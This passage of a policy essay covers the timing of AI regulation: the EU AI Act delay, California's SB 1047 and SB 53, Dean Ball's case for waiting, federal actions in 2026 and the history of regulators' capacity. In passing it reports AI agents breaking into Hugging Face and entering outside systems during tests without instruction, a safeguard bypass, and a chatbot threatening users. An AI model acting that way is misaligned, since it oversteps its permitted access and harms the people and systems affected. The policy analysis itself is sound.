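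Suppose a company launches a program for screening job applications in November 2027. It can still sell the same program to private employers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk duties, while a rival that launches in January 2028 has to meet them from the start. Under the original timetable, the duties would have covered both programs. As with chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a later start date leaves more existing products exempt.

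The exemption may matter less for software than it did for chemicals, because companies update software often and a significant change ends the exemption. But some companies may avoid such changes to keep the exemption, including changes that would make a system fairer or safer. Much will depend on what the authorities count as significant.

The EU treated older systems more strictly in its rules on labelling AI-generated content than in its rules on high-risk systems. Systems already on the market when the labelling rules began in August 2026 had four extra months, until 2 December, to comply (AKOS). A similar deadline for high-risk systems would have given companies time to adapt without exempting older products indefinitely.

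### Whether the EU is using the delay

The Omnibus postponed substantive rules but kept the obligation to build the bodies that will enforce them. This is more defensible than the deferral Congress chose for derivatives in 2000, when it also blocked regulators from collecting information. Whether it works depends mostly on national governments, whose authorities will enforce most of the postponed duties. New staff at the AI Office will help much less with those duties.

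Member states were supposed to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025. A year later, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) still said that effective enforcement depended on countries properly appointing and funding them, but did not state how many had done so. Some authorities are clearly at work, since governments compared experiences of supervising the market at a meeting in November 2026. But a count of appointed authorities would overstate readiness, because a country can name an existing ministry without giving it new powers, money or anyone who understands AI.

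The Commission has done some preparation. In November it published a draft of the form that certain users of high-risk systems will have to fill in to assess the systems' effects on people's fundamental rights. It is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 and has invited organisations to test the form. If it finishes the form soon afterwards, those users will have most of a year to prepare before the duty begins in December 2027.

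Better evidence should be available by the summer of 2027. By then the main standards should be finished, leaving companies a few months to apply them. Each country should have an authority with legal powers, a budget and technical staff, and ideally some authorities will have inspected a system together for practice. The AI Office should have filled most of its 40 new posts without losing as many experienced people. If the standards are still drafts and many authorities still lack powers, money or staff, the EU will have delayed protection by 16 months without becoming much better able to provide it.

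## California's vetoed AI bill and the two years that followed

The EU passed its AI Act and later postponed part of it. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most advanced AI models, in September 2024, then signed a narrower bill exactly a year later. SB 1047 is a useful test of the case for waiting to regulate because one of its opponents explained in detail why lawmakers would still have time to act later, and events since then bear on each part of his argument.

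### The bill and the veto

By 2024, states were regulating technology while Congress did little. More than a dozen states had passed broad privacy laws since 2018, and Colorado had passed a law against discrimination by AI systems, but SB 1047 caused more controversy than any of these laws (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have applied to developers that trained a model using at least $100 million of computing power, or spent at least $10 million modifying such a model, according to *Guide to SB 1047* by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill. These developers would have had to publish safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as a cyberattack that caused $500 million in damage. The bill would also have let the state's attorney general take them to court and protected whistleblowers.

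Both houses of the legislature passed SB 1047. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California urged Newsom to reject it, arguing that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and said that California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". In his veto message, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, he also asked whether a law should depend on a model's cost and computing power or on its actual risks.

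Newsom had a point that a model's cost is an unreliable sign of how dangerous it is. But a developer knows roughly what a model will cost before training it, while nobody can test the model for dangerous abilities until it exists. According to a California State Senate press release, Newsom also asked a group of experts that month to study frontier models and help the state develop workable rules.

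### Dean Ball's case for waiting

Dean Ball, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argued for waiting in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He thought lawmakers could write a better bill once they knew which risks were real. He also thought clear evidence would probably prompt the federal government to act, and he considered it better placed than California to regulate frontier models. He said he would not necessarily be shocked if the evidence came soon.

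In his view, waiting would be dangerous only if three things were all true:

1. Models leap from having almost no ability to do harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
2. People lose control of those models. A developer might release one for anyone to download, a company might control its own model badly, or a malicious group might build one.
3. Governments stay indifferent throughout, probably for 6 to 18 months.

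Ball found the sudden leap the most believable of the three. He doubted people would lose control, because companies that run models on their own servers can watch for suspicious users and cut them off. He also thought a company would have to be extraordinarily reckless to publish a model it knew to be dangerous. A hostile state might build one, but it would ignore California law.

He was most confident that governments would respond. During the pandemic, the federal government had taken control of much of daily life within weeks. He wrote that in an emergency it could even seize the AI companies' computers under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry.

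Requiring three conditions does make a catastrophe less likely. Suppose the chance of a sudden leap is 1/2, the chance of losing control after such a leap is 1/3, and the chance that governments then remain indifferent is 1/10. The combined chance is

1/2 × 1/3 × 1/10 = 1/60.

But a government can care about a danger and still fail to stop it. If the chance that governments fail to respond effectively in time is 1/2, for whatever reason, the result is

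1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12,

which is five times as high. The numbers are invented, but they show that Ball's argument depends on how well governments respond, and he mostly defended the claim that they would respond at all. The first condition is also stricter than it needs to be, because a danger that grows steadily can still outrun a slow legislature.

### Replies to the case for waiting

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), published by Lawfare, the law professor Matthew Tokson disputed a related argument that governments should not act on AI risks that nobody can measure. He pointed out that governments already act on rough estimates for pandemics and climate change. He cited a survey in which most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equivalent. When a catastrophe is possible and its probability is unclear,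 he recommended a "maximin" strategy of choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. He considered SB 1047 a small step in the right direction.

Maximin is easy to apply when regulation has minor drawbacks and might prevent enormous harm. It is less helpful when both regulating and not regulating could end badly, for instance if strict rules delayed a medicine that would have stopped a pandemic. Tokson accepts that regulation may be unjustified if its likely drawbacks outweigh its benefits. His argument therefore supports a modest bill like SB 1047 much more strongly than it would support a ban.

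*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that demands for evidence like Newsom's can postpone action indefinitely, because companies produce much of the evidence and choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Evidence of rare disasters is also scarce until one happens. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used the same demand for more proof to delay regulation.

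That history shows that people can abuse the argument, but not that Newsom or Ball did. Casper and colleagues are more persuasive when they distinguish substantive rules, such as a ban on a food ingredient, from rules that produce information, such as a requirement to print nutrition facts. Scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone the first kind, but it is a reason to adopt the second kind sooner. SB 1047 contained both. Ball's objection is much stronger against the duty of reasonable care than against the safety plans and whistleblower protections, which would have helped produce the evidence he wanted to wait for.

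### How Ball's view developed

Ball came to accept much of this. After the veto, he said on the Lawfare podcast that making developers' safety plans public was a good idea. In 2025, impressed by the new "reasoning" models, he supported SB 53, the successor to SB 1047. He worked in the White House for part of that year and helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan.

He remained worried about lock-in. In September 2025 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "regulation invites path dependency", and that the world was still far from understanding AI's long-term problems. In February 2026 he wrote in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that no safety or security standards existed for frontier models, but he opposed imposing any at that point because he doubted that policymakers could design them well.

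Anthropic's Mythos model changed both the debate and Ball's position that April. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, he wrote that senior officials had systematically underrated catastrophic risks, which often call for deliberate regulation because markets and lawsuits handle them badly. In an op-ed, *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he rejected both a hands-off approach and a licensing system like the FDA's.

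Ball joined OpenAI in June, so he now has a financial interest in the outcome, though he says he writes only for himself. His November essay *Iron Makes Iron* supports requiring the largest companies to give outside evaluators access, disclose worrying incidents even when they cause no harm, and undergo audits. These rules are fairly demanding, and parts of them go further than the bill he opposed in 2024. He opposes a ban on using AI to help build better AI.

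### Whether there was warning

Mythos supports Ball's expectation that there would be a warning before a catastrophe. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and at first gave it only to selected companies so they could fix the flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jay Powell called an urgent meeting of bank leaders. The advance was large but foreseeable. Ball wrote that the model's abilities were about what one would expect from its size and computing power, and that researchers had forecast them for years.

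The government learned of it because Anthropic chose to tell people. A less cautious company might have said nothing or released the model straight away. Even open companies limit what outsiders can check. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reported that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but removed so much data from the public report that sceptics had trouble judging the result. If METR is right, regulators will have less time between warnings.

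Ball's confidence that companies would control their own models has held up less well. In 2024 he discussed control mostly as a matter of catching malicious users. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic's models entered outside systems during tests, without any malicious user telling them to. These incidents show that a developer can lose control of its agents before releasing them. The incidents appear to have done far less damage than SB 1047 was written to prevent, and they are not evidence that the models meant to hurt anyone.

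Open models also shorten the time a government has to respond. They have recently caught up with closed models in hacking within about half a year, so a government that took 18 months to respond could be about a year too late, even if Ball is right that few companies would knowingly publish a dangerous model.

### State laws and attempts to block them

California's experts published their final report in June 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it leaves out SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care. Wiener's office said it turned promises companies had already made into legal duties.

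California laws normally take effect in the January after the governor signs them, so the veto delayed binding rules by about a year. No AI catastrophe happened in that year, and the state ended up with a law that even some opponents of SB 1047 supported. Ball was right on the narrow question of whether California could safely wait until 2025.

In December 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which also covers frontier developers and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois legislators have also worked on a frontier AI bill, SB 315.

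These laws were possible only because Congress had not prohibited them. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the moratorium had passed, states could not have acted on what they learned until 2035.

The Trump administration then tried to stop state AI laws without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge the laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) claimed in a proposed policy statement that federal law already overrides some of these laws. Critics doubt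 that the president or the FTC has the power to override state laws. Colorado replaced its 2024 law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits against the original.

In Utah, political pressure was enough to stop a bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and a House committee approved the bill without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill went no further. Ball's third condition was that governments would stay indifferent, but he did not consider that one government might prevent another from responding.

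The industry has a reasonable case for a single national standard. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, points to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they need to do it. Such conflicts are hardest on small companies. Using its own assumptions, CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI.

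The draft AI framework that House members published on 4 June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years and written some existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. At a panel in December, Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

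The next version, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, was narrower. It would have stopped states from adding new duties for developers on transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. After the November elections, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed to let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues report that her new version would also require more incident reporting, and audits of companies that use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-sponsor has not agreed to the changes.

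### The federal response in 2026

The White House reacted to Mythos with the June executive order on voluntary early access to models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department took a much more drastic step.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos, that Tuesday. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told officials that his staff had found a way around its safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday Anthropic received a letter placing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, according to *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026). The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic said it had to switch off both models for every customer to comply. They stayed offline for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

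Officials used an existing power. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* explains that the department can privately inform a company that a product needs an export licence. Under the rules on "deemed" exports, giving a foreigner in the United States access to a controlled product can count as exporting it. The Biden administration had also controlled exports of models but mostly avoided applying the deemed-export rules to new technologies because of their effect on American business.

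The letter showed that the government can stop a closed model within a day of a warning, the kind of speed Ball had predicted. But it was a poor fit for the danger, because a way around a model's safeguards is no safer in the hands of an American criminal than a foreign one. And because the letter was private, other developers could not learn from it how to avoid the same treatment.

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who usually favour light rules, also criticised the escalation of government intervention, and R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026) describes the worry about improvised rules. Programmable Mutter's *What the Anthropic fight says about AI regulation* argues that export controls give any administration great discretion, including the power to punish a company it dislikes. This concern is plausible because the White House was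 already feuding with Anthropic. In October the Pentagon official Emil Michael said that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, 2026).

After the Hugging Face breach, the administration returned to voluntary measures. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". A separate FTC investigation into several AI companies, opened under existing consumer protection law, could have more force than the accord.

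On 3 December the White House set dates for the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to hire auditors and form their internal teams by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies choose and pay their own auditors, so the accord's effect depends heavily on how independent those auditors are and how much they publish.

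### How quickly governments acted and with what force

| Date | Step | Effect on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 |
| June 2026 | Executive order on early access to models | Voluntary |
| 12 June 2026 | Export controls on two Anthropic models | Binding on one company, which took both models offline for 18 days |
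| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Voluntary |
| 3 December 2026 | Deadlines under the accord | Voluntary |

The response time depends heavily on what counts as a response. Commerce responded about a day after Jassy's warning. The executive order came about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and the accord came less than three months after the breach of Hugging Face. But eight months after the Mythos announcement, Congress had not passed any binding rules for frontier developers. In California, SB 53 took effect 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced, and the legislature had started well before there was clear evidence of danger. If Wiener had waited for Mythos and the process had taken as long, California's law would take effect in early 2028.

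Ball was therefore right that governments would not be indifferent. In 2024 he wrote, as a reason not to worry, that when the federal government feels threatened, "it tends to lash out aggressively". By 2026 he was warning that panic and overreaction were serious risks. Both statements are reasonable, but together they weaken the case for waiting, because a government that acts only once it is frightened is less likely to write the well-designed rules that waiting was supposed to produce.

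A fast response is also weak evidence of governance capacity. An official can send an export control letter without understanding the model, and the accord relies on auditors whom the companies hire. Meanwhile, the federal testing centre, whose experts could have judged the danger, was losing its independence. SB 53 did more to build capacity because it gives the state information regularly, although California still needs people who can interpret it.

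The federal government may yet do better. Ball's window of 6 to 18 months, counted from the Mythos announcement, runs until October 2027. A federal task force that Trump created in October 2026 is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities after 120 days, in early February (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The new Congress can take up Trahan's bill from January, but Trump could still veto it.

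## What made capacity grow, stall or shrink

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two AI models about a day after a warning, while the EPA took 45 years to impose a lasting ban on asbestos. The cases also differ in who paid for the regulator and what later weakened it.

### The eight cases compared

| Case | Trigger event | Response lag | Source of money | What eroded capacity | Did harm fall? |
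|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation safety | Grand Canyon collision, 1956 | 28 months to a new agency | Taxes on flying and general taxes | Mass dismissals in 1981, too few software specialists, ignored warnings | Yes, greatly |
| Nuclear power | None, but years of criticism | About 20 years to an independent regulator | Mostly fees from companies | Retirements, a hiring freeze, White House control | Accidents did little harm, but the harm from unbuilt reactors is disputed |
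| Chemicals | None for the 2016 reform | 45 years from EPA's first work on asbestos to a lasting ban | General taxes and company fees | A very high burden of proof, later staff losses | Partly, often through other laws |
| Derivatives and banks | Financial crisis, 2008 | 12 years from the CFTC's questions to the Dodd-Frank Act | Congress (CFTC), the central bank's own income (Federal Reserve) | Limits set by Congress, weaker supervision after 2018 | Partly, as banks hold more capital |
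| Genetic engineering | A planned experiment with a tumour virus, 1971 | 5 years to the NIH guidelines | Research funds (NIH), Congress and company fees (FDA) | Missing reports of side effects, turnover at the FDA | The feared laboratory outbreaks did not happen |
| AI testing institutes | None | No binding powers yet | Government budgets | White House control of the American centre | Too early to tell |
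| EU AI Act | None | About 5 years from proposal to enforcement powers | EU and national budgets | Late standards, slow hiring | Too early to tell |
| California's AI bills | None | 23 months from the first bill to a law in force | State budget | A veto, federal pressure on states | Too early to tell |

These lags start from different events, so they cannot be used to rank the regulators. The asbestos lag would be far longer if it started from the first medical warnings, and the EU lag starts from a proposal rather than evidence of harm.

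Regulators lost capacity under every kind of funding. Company fees did not protect the NRC from a federal hiring freeze, and the Federal Reserve's leadership chose to shrink its supervision division. Independent funding makes it harder for Congress to cut an agency's budget, but it doesn't stop the agency's leaders from shrinking it themselves.

### Age and public attention

The best-known theory of why regulators decline is the life cycle that the political scientist Marver Bernstein described in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). In his account, reformers campaign for years to get a law, and the young agency enforces it energetically. The public then loses interest, the agency learns to get along with the industry, and in old age it mainly protects existing arrangements.

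Bernstein's account fits bank supervision after 2010 fairly well, and the FAA's reliance on Boeing's employees resembles the cosy relationship with industry that he expected of mature agencies. Other cases count against his account. The NRC was only four years old when the Three Mile Island accident happened, and it improved afterwards. The FDA built up its expertise in gene therapy when it was about a century old. The American AI testing centre stopped publishing its assessments before it was three years old.

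In *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, Meier and Plumlee (1978) followed eight regulatory agencies over their lifetimes and also found little support for the theory. As they aged, the agencies did not necessarily lose political support, and they did not become more captured or more rigid.

Appointments can change an agency much faster than age does. When OSHA, the workplace safety agency, was about ten years old, President Reagan's appointee Thorne Auchter set out to make it a friend and partner of business (Boyd, 2023).

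Weingast (1978) proposed instead that an industry comes to dominate its agency when voters stop rewarding politicians for acting on an issue, and that the agency can recover if voters start to care again. Weingast's own test gave only tentative results, but the theory fits the cases better than Bernstein's because it allows for recovery. It also suggests that the attention voters paid to AI in November 2026 could strengthen regulators for a while, but would not guarantee that they stay strong.

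### Disasters as triggers

Trigger events explain several of the largest gains in capacity, including the 1958 aviation law and the Dodd-Frank Act. They also help explain the NTSB's independence. In 1974, cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners failed in flight. According to *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010), critics accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting the board's advice on the problem, and Congress then separated the board from the FAA's parent department.

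But governments also acted without a disaster when they created the NRC, wrote the EU AI Act and reformed chemical regulation in 2016. A near-disaster does not always lead to stronger regulation either. Congress restrained the CFTC soon after the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management.

American steamboats show that a disaster can also produce a law that does not work. Congress passed its first steamboat safety act in 1838, after the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded and left about 150 people dead or missing. The act required inspections but did not define a safe boiler, and district judges appointed the inspectors, so standards varied from place to place. In 1852 at least 70 people died on the *Henry Clay*, and 33 days later Congress passed a much more detailed act, but enforcement remained local. In 1865 the overloaded *Sultana*, which had a badly repaired boiler, exploded and killed an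 estimated 1,700 people or more. Congress created a national inspection service in 1871, 33 years after the first act and 64 years after Robert Fulton's steamboat began running on the Hudson.

The political opportunity that follows a shock can also pass before anyone uses it. Hatz describes how politicians seriously discussed giving an international body control over all dangerous nuclear activities between 1944 and 1951. The idea failed amid Cold War rivalry, secrecy and worries about sovereignty.

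### Outdated rules and planned revision

Policy drift best explains the failures of the Toxic Substances Control Act and of the old rule on modified aircraft that applied to the 737 MAX. It explains little about the recent losses at the NRC or the American AI centre, because officials made those changes deliberately.

Old rules can also become too strict. In 1865 the British Parliament limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Legislators were thinking of steam engines that weighed up to 14 tons and had already caused fatal accidents. Engineers later built much lighter cars, but Parliament did not raise the limit to 14 miles an hour until 1896. Critics have blamed the law for Britain's slow start in the car industry.

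Governments could reduce both problems by planning to revise their rules, but they seldom do. McCray and colleagues looked for American programmes that committed in advance to reconsidering a rule and also gathered new evidence for the purpose. They started with 32 initiatives that supposedly involved some kind of review, and only five qualified:

- EPA's health standards for air pollutants
- aircraft safety, thanks to the NTSB's investigations
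- the FDA's monitoring of medicines after approval
- nutrition standards for people
- nutrition standards for animals

This is about 16% of programmes that already looked promising, so the share among all American rules is probably much lower. The researchers called their survey preliminary and thought there might be other examples. NIH's genetic engineering guidelines look like one, because NIH tested the dangers and had a procedure for changing the rules.

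The researchers counted more than half of the 32 initiatives as failures because they could not confirm that the initiatives had been carried out or had led to real changes. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Others changed rules without collecting evidence, or collected evidence but left the rules as they were. For instance, the federal highway safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used them to adjust a rule.

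The air pollution programme shows that planned revision can bring rules into line with new research. Congress required EPA to review the standards every five years. EPA often missed the deadline, and in several cases began a review only after someone sued. But research showed that small particles did the most damage, so EPA moved from regulating visible smoke to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later to those under 2.5. Some reviews of other pollutants led EPA to relax its standards.

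In the best-known examples, the pressure to revise rules came from outside the agency. McCray and colleagues suggest that regulators worry about looking inconsistent and have little money for re-examining old rules. Companies may prefer a poor rule that stays the same to a better one that disrupts their plans. So agencies are unlikely to plan for revision unless a legislature requires it and pays for the research.

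### Capture and reputation

Regulatory capture explains part of the FAA's failure with the 737 MAX and some of the early weakness of nuclear regulation. It explains less about chemical regulation, where the EPA tried to ban asbestos and lost in court. It is also a poor explanation for what happened to the American AI testing centre, because OpenAI publicly asked for a stronger centre while the White House was taking control of it.

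Industry support for regulation does not prove capture either. Airlines and aircraft makers asked for federal rules in the 1920s, and flying became much safer. Large meatpacking companies came to support the Meat Inspection Act of 1906 because federal inspection could restore public trust after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*. The act protected the public, but the large companies also got taxpayers to pay for the inspections, and the rules were harder on their smaller competitors.

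The political scientist Daniel Carpenter studied how agencies become strong. In his account, an agency gains autonomy when many different groups come to believe that it does something valuable that no one else can do. Politicians then find it politically difficult to overrule the agency, even if the law allows them to. He developed this idea from the history of the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture, and later applied it to the FDA.

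Reputation seems to help an agency gain influence, but it offers limited protection from a president who controls the agency's appointments. Others carry out most of the NTSB's recommendations, although it cannot order them to. The British AI Security Institute may also have gained influence this way, since developers credit its findings in their own reports. The American AI centre was also known for its technical talent, but the White House still took over its work. The FDA's exceptional reputation did not prevent rapid turnover among its leaders in 2025 and 2026.

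None of these theories explains all eight cases. Public attention and political support best explain when capacity rises and falls, while legal authority and reputation affect how much of it survives a hostile government.

### Which regulators people remember

The eight cases are a poor sample of regulators in general. The older agencies are famous because they survived for a long time or failed in public. Agencies that quietly achieved nothing or closed after a few years would probably not have made the list, and neither would technologies that turned out to need no special regulator.

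Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 62% of the American federal agencies created since 1946 had disappeared by 1997, with political turnover among the main causes. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, a Wilson Quarterly summary of the same research, gives a figure of 59% (251 of 426 agencies). The agencies that closed include the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on new technologies.

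Given these figures, it is risky to assume that a new agency will still exist in twenty years. But the government did not necessarily lose most of the capacity it had built, because another body sometimes takes over an agency's work, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did when Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission.

Surviving its first few years does not make an agency safe from abolition. *Political Learning from Rare Events*, by Carpenter and Lewis, argues that politicians abolish an agency only after they have learned something about it. In its data on American agencies, the risk of closure does not simply fall with age.

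The British experience is similar. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, and agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than those that met them. Support from both main parties may therefore protect the AI Security Institute more than its good results do. An agency's design may also matter. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) notes that earlier research found a significant link between how governments set up public bodies and how likely those bodies are to survive.

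The sample is also weak because six of the eight cases are entirely American and a seventh is partly so. The recent losses of capacity at the NRC, the EPA, the FDA, the Federal Reserve and the AI testing centre also all happened under one president, so they are closer to one observation than to five.

### Late action and false alarms

Research on a wider range of hazards gives some idea of whether governments more often act too late or too early. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contains 14 studies of past hazards, including asbestos. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust had harmed people's health. Britain decided to ban white asbestos in 1998. By then asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year there, according to the agency.

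The European Environment Agency's second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) adds cases such as leaded petrol and tobacco smoke. It concludes that there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier on the health hazards it examines. It attributes the delay to slow and sometimes obstructive companies, and to institutions that favoured the status quo and the short term. The agency's *Science for precautionary decision‑making* (2013) repeats an earlier judgement that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information.

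These studies can't show how often governments act too late, because the editors of the first volume chose only cases in which governments had done so. Many authors had also taken part in the events they described, and one had helped set up the first register of a cancer caused by asbestos. That gave them expert knowledge, but perhaps also a stake in how people remember those events.

The editors looked for cases of unnecessary regulation and asked industry representatives to suggest some, but found no suitable one. Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, later reviewed 88 alleged false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the suspected risk and scientists had since become highly confident that the risk did not exist.

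Only four of the 88 cases qualified as false alarms: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and measures against saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a disease of maize. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the science was still unsettled for another third. In most of the rest, the government had never regulated the suspected risk, or the case involved another real danger or a trade-off between risks. The four false alarms mainly cost money, although the swine flu programme also caused some deaths.

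The count of false positives may be too low. It first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), Cox objected that the researchers had classed some very uncertain risks as real, for example by treating a disputed statistical association as proof of cause. He argued that even a nonexistent risk could pass as real under such criteria.

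The definition also leaves out rules that are too strict for a real danger. Asbestos roofing shingles posed some risk, so EPA's ban on them would not count as a false alarm, even at more than $70 million for each life saved. The red flag law would not count either, nor would much of the nuclear regulation that critics call too strict. The review is good evidence that governments seldom regulate entirely imaginary dangers, but much weaker evidence of how often they regulate real ones too heavily, which is the more common complaint about AI rules.

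### How AI differs from the older fields

Speed is the most obvious difference. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that how quickly people put AI to use matters more than what it can do in a laboratory. They expect adoption to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work and are cautious where safety is at stake. If they are right, institutions will have time to adapt.

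The argument for doing less now is strong for dangers that grow with adoption, such as biased hiring programs or errors in medicine. It is weaker for hacking or weapons, where one user may be enough to cause harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted them. Open models have also caught up in hacking ability in less time than California took to pass a law.

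Secrecy may not give the leading AI team much extra time. Hatz summarises an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied how Soviet spies got information out of the Manhattan Project. Ord concluded that even with security as tight as the project's, important ideas about AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. He therefore rejected plans to leave AI safety work until just before someone builds a very powerful system.

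Fast progress does not by itself prove that control is inadequate. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that existing safeguards may have enough margin to cope with a widening gap between what AI can do and society's ability to control it, while a gap that stays the same may already be dangerous.

Pay makes it harder for AI regulators to catch up. Nuclear and drug regulators also lose people to industry, but the difference in AI is extreme, as the EU's AI Office found when it tried to hire. On the other hand, a testing institute needs far fewer people than the NRC. Paying 50 specialists an extra $500,000 each would cost

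50 × $500,000 = $25 million

a year. That is two and a half times the American centre's regular budget, but a small sum for a national government. Rules on public pay, and the resentment that such salaries would cause among other officials, may be bigger obstacles than the cost.

AI companies and their investors can also spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state rules and is backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million for campaigns, including the 2026 elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours stronger safeguards. This split in the industry gives legislators more room to act than they had when banks campaigned together against higher capital requirements. But both sides can outspend the public bodies that test the models, and safeguards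 that suit one large developer may not be the ones the public needs.

AI itself may increase regulators' capacity. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier* suggests that agencies could use AI to first assess applications for permits and licences, and leave the difficult questions to people. This could help an agency with a backlog like EPA's. The essay, written by employees of the AI company Norm Ai, describes possibilities rather than measured results. It also recommends that agencies hire more engineers, so it does not present AI as a substitute for expertise. But companies can use the same tools to write longer and more persuasive applications, and a regulator that relies on a developer's model has a new reason not to offend that developer.

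The most important difference may be the kind of harm. Investigators can learn from some AI failures, such as a break-in or a faulty medical program, as they do from plane crashes. But a very capable system could cause a disaster without any smaller ones first, or gradual harm that people notice only once they depend on the technology.

But people might be able to recover from a severe AI accident. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a convincing account of human extinction has to explain both how the disaster would begin and why every attempt to intervene and recover would fail. After many serious accidents, people would still be able to respond and learn. How much they learned would depend on whether the developer kept good records and let outside investigators see them.

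## How far expected future governance justifies doing less now

Will Rinehart (2025) argues in *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, that the best response to a widening gap between technology and law is often to wait, because a government that changes its rules for every innovation risks getting them wrong. People usually draw the opposite conclusion from the speed of AI and cite it as a reason to regulate soon.

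### The option to regulate later

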